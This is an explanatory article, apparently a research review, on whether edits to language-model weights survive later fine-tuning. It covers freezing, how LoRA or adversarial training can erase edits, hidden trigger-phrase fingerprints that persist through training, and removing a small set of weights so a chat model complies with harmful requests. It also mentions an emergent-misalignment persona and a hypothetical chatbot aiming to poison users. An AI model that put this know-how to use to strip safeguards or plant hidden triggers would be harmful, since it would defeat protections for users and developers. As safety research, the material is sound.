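# Protecting an edited part of a neural network from later training

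## What an edit is and why later training can undo it

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, which are adjusted during training. An edit is a direct change to chosen weights after training, meant to change one behaviour and leave the rest alone. Researchers have used edits to rewrite single facts, shorten a chatbot's answers and change how readily it refuses requests. Companies and hobbyists often train existing models again to adapt them to new tasks. This training changes the weights to suit the new data, and the edited behaviour may fade or vanish as a result.

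### Weights, layers and training

Most of the research concerns language models. These networks take in text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and output a probability for every possible next token. They compute in layers. Each layer takes in vectors, which are lists of numbers, multiplies them by its weight matrices, applies some simple non-linear functions and adds the result to a running total that is passed to the next layer. GPT-2 XL, an old model used in many editing experiments, has 1.5 billion weights and 48 layers. Layers that compute before an edited layer are upstream of it, and those that compute after it are downstream.

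Training needs a loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on some examples. For a language model this is usually minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct next token. The gradient of the loss, written ∇L, lists one slope per weight: how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step against its slope,

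θ′ = θ − η∇L(θ),

where θ stands for all the weights together and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Pretraining repeats this over an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning is the same procedure on a smaller and more specific dataset.

Full fine-tuning updates every weight. *LoRA* (2021) introduced a method that leaves the original matrix W fixed and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that the layer computes with W + BA. On GPT-3, this cut the number of trainable weights by a factor of 10,000. LoRA can undo an edit even though it leaves the edited weights unchanged, because the layer's output depends on the sum, and BA can cancel what the edit added to W. Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025) found in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?* that LoRA does make many edited facts fail.

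### A rank-one edit

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known editing method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). In the paper's running example, the edit changes GPT-2 XL's answer about where the Space Needle is from Seattle, which is correct, to Paris.

They first looked for where the network recalls such a fact. They scrambled the network's representation of the subject's name, which lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average across 1,000 facts. They then restored one internal state at a time to see which brought the answer back. Restoring the output of a single feed-forward module (the part of a layer that processes each token by itself) in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered up to 6.6 points. Restoring attention, the part that carries information between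 tokens, recovered only 1.6 points at that position.

ROME treats the second weight matrix W of such a module as a lookup table. The incoming vector k, the key, stands for the subject. The outgoing vector Wk, the value, carries what the model associates with that subject. The edit has to produce a matrix W′ that returns a new value v for the same key, so that W′k = v. The simplest matrix that does this is

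W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk).

Multiplying both sides by k confirms this, because the fraction becomes v − Wk and the total becomes v. The added matrix is "rank one", meaning that it is one column times one row. For another key q, the output shifts by (v − Wk) times (k·q)/(k·k), so a key at right angles to k gets the same value as before. ROME replaces kᵀ with (C⁻¹k)ᵀ in both the numerator and the denominator, where C summarises the keys that the layer receives on a sample of Wikipedia text. This disturbs the layer's other associations as little as possible.

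Meng and colleagues computed k by averaging the module's internal activity at the end of the subject's name across 50 short random texts placed before the name. They found v by searching for an output vector that made the network answer "Paris", while penalizing changes to what it predicted after "Space Needle is a". On a standard benchmark, the edits worked in 99.8% of cases.

Other edits have a similar form. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, compared a model's internal activity on prompts that ask for brief answers with its activity on prompts that invite long ones, and took the average difference as a direction d. They then set W′ = W + a·ddᵀW, which multiplies the matrix's output along d by 1 + a. Across five models with 3 to 14 billion weights, the average answer shrank from 107.8 tokens to 60.7.

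### Which edits researchers have tested, and the missing case of goals

Researchers have measured how well three kinds of change last through later training: rewriting facts, changing the model's refusals or style (such as brevity), and removing knowledge to make the model lose a dangerous ability.

Removing facts from a network may leave its goals intact. *How model editing could help with the alignment problem* gives the example of a chatbot from which someone has edited out every fact about poisonous mushrooms. If the chatbot aimed to get people poisoned, it could still talk users out of taking precautions. The essay lists editing goals as future work, and no published experiment seems to have located a goal inside a network, edited it in the weights and then trained the network further. Existing studies cover only parts of such an experiment. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving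 Policy Network* (2023), researchers found 11 internal channels that tracked the cheese a small agent had learned to reach, and they redirected the agent by overwriting those channels. This changed the network's temporary activity rather than its weights, and moving the real cheese still redirected the agent better, so the researchers had not found everything that represented the goal. *CounterMoral* (2026) applied ROME and similar methods to moral judgements, which are closer to goals than facts such as a tower's location are, but did not train the models further after the edits.

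The closest evidence on weight edits comes from Nadaf (2026), *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. Fine-tuning a model on narrow bad advice can make it misbehave broadly, and Nadaf traced this in one 14-billion-weight model to a small set of directions that correspond to a reckless persona. Three different weight edits failed to remove the disposition. After the most informative edit, injecting the persona signal brought the misbehaviour back at the same dose that produces it in the unedited model. The test involved no further training, so it bears more on whether such an edit works at all than on how long it lasts.

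### What one training step does to an edit

Let S(θ) be a score for the edit, for instance the log-probability of "Paris" minus the log-probability of "Seattle". When the weights move by a small amount Δ, the score changes by about ∇S·Δ: each weight's slope times the distance it moved, summed over all weights. A step of later training with loss L sets Δ = −η∇L. Putting that in gives

S(θ′) − S(θ) ≈ −η ∇S·∇L.

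When the dot product is positive, changes that lower the new loss also lower the score, so the edit weakens. When it is negative, the edit strengthens.

Suppose a network has only two weights, and the score has slopes (2, 1) while the new loss has slopes (1, −1). The dot product is 2 − 1 = 1, so a step with η = 0.01 lowers the score by 0.01. If we freeze the first weight, meaning we exclude it from updates, only the −1 remains and the score rises by 0.01. If we freeze the second weight instead, only the 2 remains and the score falls by 0.02. Freezing removes terms from the dot product, and whether that helps depends on which terms it removes.

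In a real network the sum runs over billions of weights, most of them outside the edited layer. Upstream weights produce the key k, so if they shift, the edited layer receives a slightly different key and no longer returns v. Downstream weights turn v into the word "Paris", so the output can also change if they shift.

The formula holds only for small steps, and the gradients change during training. Still, there is some evidence that the first step helps predict later changes. For many groups of prompts, Nadaf multiplied the first update of a fine-tuning run by the gradient of a misbehaviour score, then compared the products with how much the score actually changed over up to 375 steps. The correlation was 0.77 to 0.80, though much of it arises because some prompts' scores change easily under any training. The trait was also instilled by training rather than by an edit, so the result applies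 to edits only by analogy.

The dot product also distinguishes two ways of losing an edit. One is chance interference, where the new data has nothing to do with the Space Needle, but the two gradients share weights, so their dot product is rarely exactly zero. Its sign can differ from batch to batch, so some of the effect cancels, but not necessarily all of it. In Nadaf's measurements, the gradient from harmless chat had a small cosine of 0.023 with the gradient of the misbehaviour score, but a random direction gave only about 0.000003.

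The other way is training that opposes the edit. If the new data contains the sentence "The Space Needle is in Seattle", lowering the loss on that sentence means raising the probability of "Seattle", which almost by definition lowers S. Training keeps pushing S down until the model has learned the sentence.

Later training, meaning any training after the edit, therefore comes in three kinds. Ordinary fine-tuning, also called benign fine-tuning, uses data unrelated to the edit and isn't meant to remove it, as when a company trains the model on customer emails. Conflicting fine-tuning uses data that rewards the old behaviour, but again without any intent to remove the edit, as when the company's dataset happens to include a travel guide to Seattle. In adversarial fine-tuning, someone wants to remove the edit. They can choose data that makes the dot product large, raise the learning rate, and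 keep training, checking S along the way, until S collapses.

The distinction between the first two kinds is less clear in real datasets. Glass and colleagues fine-tuned their models on a general instruction dataset in which roughly one example per thousand opposed their refusal edit. That edit lost much more of its effect than the brevity edit, which the data hardly contradicted.

### The old answer under the new one

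Evidence suggests that the old fact survives a ROME edit. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) made thousands of separate ROME edits and then trained a single mask to apply to every edit. The mask is a pattern of positions in the edited matrix to set to zero. On GPT-2 XL, zeroing 10% of the edited layer's weights reversed 83% of the edits used to train the mask and 82% of edits not used in training. An edit counted as reversed if the model again gave the original answer a higher probability than the edited one. For 77% of the edits not used in training, the model's top prediction also matched the original model's.

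Their explanation is that the edited layer emits a signal about 35 times the usual size in GPT-2 XL. Attention in later layers concentrates on that signal, so the original fact never reaches the output, even though later feed-forward modules still process it. When the researchers kept the mask in place during editing, the success rate of new edits fell from 98% to 38%. The results were similar for MEMIT, a successor of ROME that edits many facts at once, and on two newer models, where the masks reversed 68% to 79% of unseen edits. However, the unseen facts came from the same ten relations as the training facts, so this was a limited test of generality.

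A result in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Wen and Zhang, 2025) seems to contradict this. Wen and Zhang used ROME to make GPT-2 XL attribute Windows Mobile 6.5 to Apple, then fine-tuned it on web text from which they had removed every passage sharing a content word with the prompt or the true answer. The probability of "Apple" fell from 0.99 to 0.30 in less than half a pass through the data. But the true answer, "Microsoft", did not return, and after two passes the leading answers were "Intel" at 0.25 and "Nokia" at 0.15. Wen and Zhang concluded that ROME erases old knowledge well.

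The two findings are compatible, and the mask is the better test of erasure. Holmov and colleagues searched for a mask that would bring back the old answer, and the one they found also worked on facts outside the search. Training on unrelated web text weakens the edit's signal without searching for the old answer, and the model then outputs some plausible company. So ordinary fine-tuning can break an edit without restoring the old behaviour, but someone trying to restore it has less to rebuild than the edit's success rate suggests.

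### Drift back towards pretraining

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue more broadly that fine-tuned models have a standing tendency to revert toward their earlier behavior. They call this tendency elasticity. They treat a language model as a compressor of all its training data, since predicting text well and compressing it well are mathematically the same task. A model of limited size compressing a huge dataset and a small one together will fit the huge one first. They then derive that when the model trains on a little new data, its fit to each old dataset worsens at a rate inversely proportional to that dataset's size.

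"Language Models Resist Alignment" compares the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning to two springs joined end to end. Pretraining, with its trillions of tokens, is the stiff spring, and the few thousand examples that taught the model to be polite or safe are the weak one. Later training pulls on both, and the weak spring stretches much more.

Ji and colleagues report two sets of experiments alongside the theory. In the first, they saved copies of a model at successive stages of fine-tuning, then trained later copies on the answers of earlier ones and earlier copies on the answers of later ones. Training a later copy on earlier answers gave the lower loss in every comparison, though the gap ranged from clear (0.159 against 0.202) to negligible (0.1719 against 0.1721). In the second, they trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of good behaviour and then on a smaller number of examples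 of bad behaviour. Models with more good training lost the good behaviour faster at first, and then the decline levelled off. The effect grew with model size and with the amount of pretraining.

The second experiment used data that opposed the trained behaviour, so it shows how conflicting fine-tuning works but not whether harmless data has the same effect. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) partly address this question in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*. They fine-tuned safety-trained models on 3,000 harmless instruction examples at a time, and the examples with the largest gradients left the models closer to their pretrained versions than examples with moderate gradients did. It is less clear whether those gradients point back towards the pretrained weights, because the correlations were modest (0.18 to 0.41) and appeared only in the last layer.

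For edits, elasticity is suggestive at best. The theorem concerns behaviour learned from datasets, whereas a rank-one edit is computed from a formula. The theorem also assumes a particular distribution of the data, which is its main stated limitation. One could compare an edit to a very weak spring, but nobody has derived that, and the Windows Mobile model did not go back to answering "Microsoft".

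### Edited weights, edited behaviour and the person doing the training

Many weights outside the edit also contribute to its score, so the edited numbers can survive later training while the behaviour disappears. Glass and colleagues measured both the weights and the behaviour. In 20 full fine-tuning runs, where every weight could change, training reversed at most 0.79% of the weight edit, but its effect on answer length varied widely between models. In Llama 3.2 3B, answers averaged 53.2 tokens both before and after supervised fine-tuning. In SOLAR 10.7B, the edit had cut answers from 126.5 tokens to 72.1, and the same training brought them back to 128.2 even though the edit was still in the weights. Glass and colleagues suppose that the model develops other pathways around the edit, but they did not trace them.

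Keeping the edited weights is therefore a separate aim from keeping the edited behaviour, and only the behaviour matters much to a developer. This is why edit survival is defined by behaviour, as the share of successful edits that still work after later training.

A developer's options also depend on who does the later training. A trainer who cooperates can freeze layers, add a penalty to the loss, mix examples that reinforce the edit into the data, and test the score S before release. The developer can't rely on any of these steps if the trainer is hostile or doesn't know about the edit. Freezing, for example, is a setting in the training script, and whoever downloads the model writes their own script, so any protection against that person has to be in the weights when they are released.

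## Freezing the edited weights

The simplest way to protect an edit is to freeze the weights it changed, so that later training leaves them exactly as the edit set them. Freezing adds almost no overhead and requires knowing only where the edit is. How well it protects the edited behaviour depends on which other weights can still change and on some details of the training software that are easy to get wrong.

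### How to freeze a weight

In PyTorch, the software library used in most of this research, each weight matrix has a setting that controls whether the library computes a gradient for it. Turning the setting off before training leaves the matrix without a gradient, so the optimizer, which uses gradients to update weights, skips it. Leaving the matrix off the optimizer's list of weights also prevents the optimizer from updating it.

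Setting the gradient to zero looks equivalent but isn't. Trainers sometimes do this to freeze some entries of a matrix while training the rest, because the switch works only on whole matrices. Under plain gradient descent, a zero gradient does mean no movement. But the standard optimizer for language models is AdamW, and its update is roughly

θ′ = θ − η·m/(√v + ε) − ηλθ.

Here m, the momentum, is a running average of recent gradients, v is a running average of their squares, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The last term is weight decay, which keeps weights from growing large by shrinking each one by a small fraction ηλ at every step, even when its gradient is zero. The momentum term also keeps moving a weight for a while after its gradient becomes zero.

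The learning rate and weight decay determine whether a weight with zero gradient shrinks enough to affect an edit. Wen and Zhang fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on web text with a learning rate of 0.00005 and a weight decay of 0.01. At those settings, such a weight would lose about 0.05% of its value in 1,000 steps, which is too little to affect an edit. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 0.1, which are ordinary values for pretraining a small model, it would lose 63% in 10,000 steps.

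Momentum usually does less harm. At the common setting, m shrinks by a tenth per step, so the leftover movement adds up to about nine ordinary steps. A fresh optimizer starts with m at zero, so this movement occurs only when someone freezes weights partway through a run or reloads the optimizer's saved state after the edit. Saving a copy of the edited weights and writing it back after every step avoids both problems.

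LoRA can undo the edit even though it freezes all the original matrices, because the product BA that it adds to the edited matrix can cancel the change. To freeze what the layer computes, the trainer has to leave the edited matrix off the list of matrices that receive a LoRA pair.

Shared matrices can also cause problems. GPT-2 uses one matrix to turn input tokens into vectors at the bottom of the network and to turn the final vector into token probabilities at the top. If someone freezes the bottom layers but leaves this matrix trainable because the top of the network also uses it, the input to every frozen layer changes during training.

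### An intact weight with no effect

An edited weight can lose its effect even if it is frozen. For example, a network with two weights, f(x) = w₂·w₁·x, computes f(x) = x when both weights equal 1. A developer halves the output by freezing w₁ at 0.5. If someone then trains the network on data where the right answer is f(x) = x, training can raise w₂ to 2, which restores the original output.

If the loss is the squared error ½(0.5w₂ − 1)² at x = 1, its slope with respect to w₂ is 0.5(0.5w₂ − 1). With a learning rate of 1, w₂ goes from 1 to 1.25, then to 1.44 and 1.58, closing a quarter of the remaining distance to 2 at each step. At w₂ = 2, the network computes 2 × 0.5 × x = x, so the edit no longer affects the output even though the edited weight is still 0.5.

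Without the freeze, and with small steps, w₁ would have risen to about 0.83 and w₂ to about 1.20, which also multiply to 1. So the freeze changed where the correction happened but didn't prevent it. It also slowed the correction. At the start, the output moves towards x at a fifth of the speed it would have with both weights free. But this only delays a trainer who keeps going until the loss is low enough.

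This is a small example of conflicting fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't pull w₂ towards 2 in particular, so w₂ might stay roughly where it was, but this isn't guaranteed. For example, SOLAR 10.7B lost its brevity edit after fine-tuning on a general instruction dataset.

### What freezing guarantees

If the edit had been made to w₂ instead, training would have raised w₁ to 2, so weights on either side of a frozen weight can compensate for the edit. In a real network, a trainer can completely prevent compensation on one of those sides.

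An edited layer's output depends only on the input text and the weights up to and including that layer. If the trainer freezes all these weights, including the matrix that turns tokens into vectors, the layer's output for "The Space Needle is in" stays exactly the same after any amount of training on any data. Only later layers can then undo the edit, by learning to ignore or override that output.

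Freezing only the edited layer doesn't guarantee that the edit survives, because training earlier layers can change the key k to another vector q. This scales the effect of a simple rank-one edit by (k·q)/(k·k). If q is as long as k but points 60 degrees away from it, the edit has half its original strength, and at 90 degrees it has none. ROME's version of the formula gives extra weight to directions that ordinary text seldom uses, so even a small shift along one of them can matter.

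The guarantee leaves fewer layers free to learn when the edit is later in the network. In GPT-2 XL, freezing everything up to layer 6 leaves 42 layers free, while freezing everything up to layer 45 leaves three. Shielding an early edit from upstream changes therefore restricts training less, but the many layers after the edit could override it.

### One edit at a time in GPT-2 XL

Wen and Zhang ran the best-controlled test of freezing. They took 50 facts from CounterFact, a standard collection that pairs each true answer with a false one. GPT-2 XL knew these facts with some confidence, meaning that it gave the right answer a probability at least 0.1 higher than the next most likely answer. They edited the false answers into the model and then fine-tuned it. For comparison, they tracked another 100 unedited facts that the model had learned in pretraining.

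They compared four ways of making the edit. ROME edited layer 6, and plain fine-tuning on the new fact changed a single matrix in layer 1. MEMIT wrote ten facts at once across layers 3 to 8. MALMEN, which trains a second network to convert gradients into weight changes, edited the last six layers. In every case, they kept editing until the new answer was the model's top prediction, so all the edits worked before the later training began.

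The later training consisted of four tasks, each with a fixed stopping point:

| Task | Training data | Stopping point |
|---|---|---|
| Web text | 60,000 passages from Common Crawl | Validation loss below 3.1 |
| New facts | 3,000 CounterFact facts that the model had got wrong | Accuracy above 70% |
| Sentiment classification | 25,000 film reviews | Accuracy above 95% |
| Instruction following | 10,000 instructions with answers | Validation loss below 2.5 or 1.7 (the paper gives both) |

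A model that trains for longer will usually lose more of its edits. Wen and Zhang stopped every model at the same level of performance, which let them compare edits that had gone through a similar amount of learning. They also removed text related to the edited facts from the training data, which makes this a fairly clean test of ordinary fine-tuning.

Most edited facts survived less well than pretrained ones. Editing cut the model's recall of the pretrained facts from 100% to about 80%, but the later training hardly reduced it further. ROME and MEMIT edits did worst on web text, film reviews and instructions, but ROME edits did best of all on the new-facts task. Wen and Zhang suspect this is because the training examples had the same short format as the edits. MALMEN's edits survived about as well as pretrained facts on every task except new facts.

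The pattern was similar in a larger model, Llama 3 8B, after instruction training on 100,000 examples. In that model, 37% of ROME edits, 63% of the single-matrix edits and 82% of MALMEN edits survived. Recall of pretrained facts was 82% to 83%. MALMEN's edits were in the last layers and the others were in early ones, so its higher survival rate could be due to the method, the location or both.

The freezing tests returned to GPT-2 XL and used only ROME and the single-matrix edits. One test placed the edit in layer 1, froze the early layers, and trained only those after layer 10, 20, 30 or 40. More edits survived as more layers were frozen. When only the layers after layer 40 were trained, edited facts survived as well as pretrained ones. Recall of the pretrained facts was about the same at every threshold. Models with more frozen layers trained for more epochs to reach the same stopping point,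 so the edits did not survive merely because the models had learned less.

This test also shows the limits of the guarantee. In all four settings, the edited layer and everything before it were frozen, so the edited layer's output could not have changed unless the matrix that GPT-2 shares between input and output was still being trained. Yet more edits failed when training began after layer 10 than when it began after layer 40. The extra failures must have come from training the downstream layers, which can apparently break an edit even when the training data has no connection to the edited facts.

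Wen and Zhang also put the edit in layer 10 and trained only five consecutive layers at a time. Survival was lowest when those layers were centred on the edit, and rose as the trained layers got further from it. Recall of pretrained facts did not depend on which layers were trained. Wen and Zhang think this suggests that an edited fact is concentrated in one layer, while a pretrained fact is spread over many.

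With 50 facts, each survival rate has a standard error of 6 or 7 percentage points, so "as well as pretrained facts" is approximate. Wen and Zhang also point out that freezing slows training and limits what a model can learn. If a model has many edits in different layers, there may be nothing left to train. Eight layers were enough to reach the matched stopping point, which partly addresses the concern about learning, but harder tasks might need more.

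### Hundreds or thousands of edits at once

Cheng and colleagues tested many more combinations (254), with less control over how much each model learned. They edited GPT-2 XL and two other older models, GPT-J (6 billion weights) and Llama 2 (7 billion). Their main editing methods were MEMIT and AlphaEdit, a later method that confines each edit to directions the model's stored knowledge hardly uses. They then trained the models on commonsense questions using full fine-tuning, LoRA, or DoRA, a variant of LoRA that adjusts the length and direction of weight vectors separately.

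The next table gives the percentage of edits that worked before and after this training, for batches of 1,000 edits from zsRE, a question-answering dataset. An edit counts as working only if the new answer is the model's top prediction.

| Model and editing method | Before | After LoRA | After DoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 99.1 | 84.5 | 85.3 | 98.7 |
| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | 99.3 | 84.7 | 81.7 | 99.0 |
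| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 77.9 | 43.5 | 45.2 | 81.2 |
| GPT-2 XL, AlphaEdit | 93.1 | 54.5 | 55.1 | 24.7 |
| Llama 2, MEMIT | 51.4 | 46.5 | 46.0 | 10.2 |
| Llama 2, AlphaEdit | 93.2 | 50.5 | 51.5 | 24.4 |

LoRA and DoRA removed edits in every row of the results. Full fine-tuning left the edits in GPT-J almost intact but removed most of those in Llama 2. Cheng and colleagues suggest that GPT-J's larger edited matrices make its edits harder to remove, but they did not test this. Training may also have changed some models more than others, since they did not match how much each model learned.

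The content of the training data also mattered. GPT-J scored 89.9% on a batch of 100 MEMIT edits after DoRA training on commonsense questions, but 75.6% after DoRA training on HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that require combining several facts. Most of the other comparisons that Cheng and colleagues report show the same pattern.

An overall success rate can hide a lot of turnover, because some edits start to work as others stop. Cheng and colleagues therefore introduced the edit flip ratio, the share of initially successful edits that fail after fine-tuning, which is one minus edit survival. With 10,000 CounterFact edits made by MEMIT in GPT-J, LoRA lowered the success rate by only 4.8 points, but 22.4% of the successful edits had flipped, while others had begun to work. One edit was supposed to make English the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux. The model answered "United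 States" before fine-tuning and "English" afterward. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to interference between edits made in the same batch, and say that fine-tuning sometimes removes the competing edit.

They also read through individual cases and noticed that edits to common words such as "English" and "piano" tended to last, while edits to rare words such as "Lecanorales", an order of lichens, tended to fail. As in the Windows Mobile case, the old answer did not always return when an edit failed. They had changed the model's answer for where the engraver Laurent Cars worked from Paris to Philadelphia, and after fine-tuning the answer became London.

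Some of the reported flip ratios can't be right. The success rate falls only when edits stop working, so the share of flipped edits should be at least as large as the fall. But for 100 AlphaEdit edits in GPT-J, the success rate on zsRE fell from 99.3% to 84.7% after LoRA, and the reported flip ratio is zero. With 10,000 edits and DoRA, the success rate fell by 66 points, and the reported flip ratio is again zero. Partial credit for multi-word answers might explain a small gap, but hardly one of 66 points. The success rates are probably more reliable, and they suggest more damage than the flip ratios do. In the case with the highest zsRE flip ratio in GPT-J, 25.3%, the success rate fell from 89.8% to 50.0%.

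To find out why edits fail, Cheng and colleagues measured activation drift, or how far the vectors inside the network move from their original values. They used 80 prompts, half about edited facts and half from the fine-tuning tasks. Editing moved the activations a little, mainly from the edited layers onwards. Fine-tuning moved them much further in every layer, in a direction nearly at right angles to the edit's. Because activations also moved in the layers before the edit, the edited layers must have been receiving different keys. Edits that later failed had initially caused smaller shifts than edits that lasted.

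Finally, to test freezing, they used AlphaEdit to make CounterFact edits in Llama 2, then trained all the layers, only the edited layers, or only the unedited layers. The table gives the percentage of edits that worked.

| Layers trained after the edit | 100 edits | 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.0 | 100.0 |
| All | 98.0 | 90.6 |
| Only the edited layers | 66.0 | 57.8 |
| Only the other layers | 72.0 | 60.3 |

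Freezing the edited layers and training the rest cut the success rate from 96% to 72%. CounterFact is also a lenient test, because it counts an edit as successful if the new answer is more probable than the original. The unedited model scored 20%, and a model with no preference between the two answers would score about 50%.

Oddly, freezing the edited layers seems to have been worse than freezing nothing. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to each layer having to change more when fewer layers train. That explanation isn't very convincing, because most layers were still training when only the edited ones were frozen.

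The figures for training all layers, 98.00 and 90.55, look like a copying error. They are identical to the paper's main results for GPT-2 XL after DoRA, and they conflict with its main results for Llama 2, which give a success rate of 48% to 66% for the same 100 edits, depending on the type of fine-tuning, and 49% to 57% for the 1,000. There may be other copying errors, because the main results also repeat a row of Llama 2 figures under both datasets. If Llama 2's own figures belong in the table, then freezing the edited layers saved some edits, though not many. Either way, freezing left a large share of the edits unprotected.

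### Why the two results might differ

In Wen and Zhang's experiment, freezing brought edits up to the level of pretrained facts. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, the success rate at 100 edits was a quarter lower than the edited model's and more than a quarter lower than the all-layer figure. The results may differ because the experiments froze different layers. Wen and Zhang froze everything up to the edit and, in their best setting, about 39 layers beyond it. Cheng and colleagues froze only the edited layers, so training could change both the keys coming from earlier layers and how later layers used the output.

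Neither paper tests this explanation, and the experiments differ in many other ways. Wen and Zhang made single edits with ROME or plain fine-tuning in GPT-2 XL and stopped at matched performance. Cheng and colleagues made at least 100 AlphaEdit edits in Llama 2, didn't match performance, and defined success differently. Upstream changes may also have mattered little. Wen and Zhang's own results suggest that downstream training alone can break edits, and Cheng and colleagues left nearly all the downstream layers unfrozen.

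A direct test would be to train copies of one edited model to the same performance, updating only the upstream layers, only the downstream layers, or both. If most edits failed when only the upstream layers were trained, changes in the keys would be the main cause.

A cooperative trainer should probably freeze everything up to and including the edited layer, and as many later layers as the new task allows. Freezing the earlier layers keeps the keys from changing, and freezing later ones leaves fewer layers that could override the edit. This may lower performance on the new task. Even freezing only the edited layers lowered Llama 2's score on the commonsense questions from 81.7% to 80.6% with 100 edits, and from 81.0% to 72.5% with 1,000.

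### Edits built to last

Another approach is to make the edit more robust, so that it survives later training without freezing any weights. Wen and Zhang suggest that pretrained facts last because the model learned them from many different sentences, whereas an edit usually changes a few layers using one phrasing. If they are right, an edit computed from many paraphrases of a fact should last longer than an edit computed from one. The random text in ROME's procedure adds a little of this variety, but the subject's name stays the same.

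Some very durable edits, however, rely on a single exact phrase. These are ownership fingerprints, secret questions and answers that a developer plants in a model before releasing it. If the developer suspects that someone else's website is running the model, they can ask the secret question and check for the planted answer. This only works if the fingerprint survives any fine-tuning by the other party.

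In *FPEdit*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) planted ten such pairs in each of four older models with 6 to 8 billion weights. A typical pair makes the model answer "MICROSOFT" to the prompt "MODEL OWNER". Their editing method is based on AlphaEdit, but computes the key from the trigger phrase alone, without the random text. They then fine-tuned the models for three epochs on instruction datasets of 15,000 to 52,000 examples. The models still gave the planted answer 98.25% of the time on average after full fine-tuning, and 99.58% after LoRA. The lowest figure for any model and dataset was 94%.

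These figures measure only whether the exact trigger works. Wang and colleagues did not want paraphrases to work, because ordinary users would then be more likely to set off the fingerprint by accident. So an edit can last without a variety of phrasings, although variety might still help an edit that has to work for many phrasings.

Llama 2 kept 97% to 100% of these fingerprints after full fine-tuning, but in Cheng and colleagues' experiments its success rate on ordinary AlphaEdit edits fell to about half or less. The fingerprints were far fewer than those edits, and they didn't have to displace well-established facts, because Wang and colleagues chose answers that the unedited model hardly associated with the trigger. Instruction datasets also rarely contain anything like "MODEL OWNER" in capitals, so the fingerprints had less competition from the fine-tuning data.

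The choice of trigger may matter more than the editing. Wang and colleagues also planted the same pairs by ordinary fine-tuning, and those fingerprints barely decayed either. Only 72.8% of them worked at first, but 74.3% worked after LoRA training, and the figure was no lower after full fine-tuning. The main advantage of editing was that nearly all the fingerprints worked at first.

Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Construction-Driven Injection*, took the idea of an out-of-the-way trigger further. Their triggers mix words from languages that are less common in training data, including Bengali, Thai and Swedish. Their method, LCFEdit, starts from an AlphaEdit update Δ and changes it to

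Δ′ = (1 − α)Δ + αΔP,

where P keeps only the main directions that Wikipedia text in the trigger's language produces inside the edited layer. With α at 0.25, the part of the edit along those directions stays at full strength and the rest shrinks by a quarter. The hope is that fine-tuning on English text produces only small gradients along those directions. In terms of the formula for a single training step, this would make the dot product ∇S·∇L small.

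To check this, they measured gradients during fine-tuning on English instructions. The vectors for tokens in their mixed-language triggers received gradients about 24 times smaller than those for tokens in English fingerprints. This is only indirect evidence for the idea, because these vectors are at the input of the network and the edit is in later layers. The average token in the vocabulary also received a smaller gradient than the trigger tokens.

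Cui and colleagues tested the fingerprints on Qwen3.5-9B, a much newer model than those in the other studies. They compared LCFEdit with plain AlphaEdit, FPEdit and MCEdit, another fingerprinting method. They then trained the edited models with LoRA on 6,000 examples of either general instructions or mathematics problems. The figures are the percentages of fingerprints that worked.

| Method | Before | After general instructions | After mathematics |
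|---|---|---|---|
| LCFEdit | 99.6 | 87.8 | 93.8 |
| MCEdit | 98.5 | 82.6 | 91.7 |
| FPEdit | 94.7 | 78.0 | 84.9 |
| AlphaEdit | 69.7 | 53.0 | 59.0 |

These fingerprints survived even though the edited layers weren't frozen. The LoRA matrices were attached to the same type of matrix that the edits had changed, so training could have cancelled the edits directly. But each fingerprinting method used its own triggers, so it's hard to say how much of LCFEdit's lead comes from the way it edits. Model size also seems to matter. In Qwen3.5-0.8B, LCFEdit's success rate fell from 93.3% to 55.4% after training on general instructions, although the learning rate was almost 40 times lower. Cui and colleagues used only LoRA, so it isn't clear how well these fingerprints would survive full fine-tuning.

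Other edits may not last this well, because someone designing a fingerprint can pick a trigger that almost never appears in ordinary training data. An edit to a chatbot's refusals has to work on the kinds of requests people make, and fine-tuning data is full of similar text. Keeping the trigger secret also helps protect the fingerprint, since anyone who learned the phrase could train the model to answer it differently.

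## Freezing the layers that carry refusal

Most of the edited facts in these experiments went through training on unrelated data. Many researchers have tested refusal more harshly, by training models on data that directly counteracts it. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, so refusal isn't strictly an edit, and any weight in the network may contribute to it. Researchers have still tried to find and freeze the weights that matter most to refusal, much as a developer might freeze an edit.

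### How researchers locate refusal

One approach scores every weight by how much the model's refusals depend on it. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, collected harmful requests with suitable refusals and calculated, for each weight w in two Llama 2 chat models,

|w · ∂L/∂w|,

where L is the loss on the refusals. Setting w to zero moves it by a distance of w, so the product estimates how much the loss would change if the weight disappeared.

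Removing the highest-scoring weights lowered the smaller model's average accuracy on six standard tests from 58% to about 35%, so those weights mattered for more than refusal. Wei and colleagues therefore scored the weights again on ordinary instructions and excluded those that ranked highly on both lists. The weights left on the first list made up less than 3% of the model. With only these removed, the model complied with almost every harmful request, but its accuracy stayed above 50%.

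Wei and colleagues call these weights safety-critical neurons, although each is a single entry in a matrix. Other methods give different shares. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* compares neurons' activity and puts the share at about 5%, while Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) put it below 1% in *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*.

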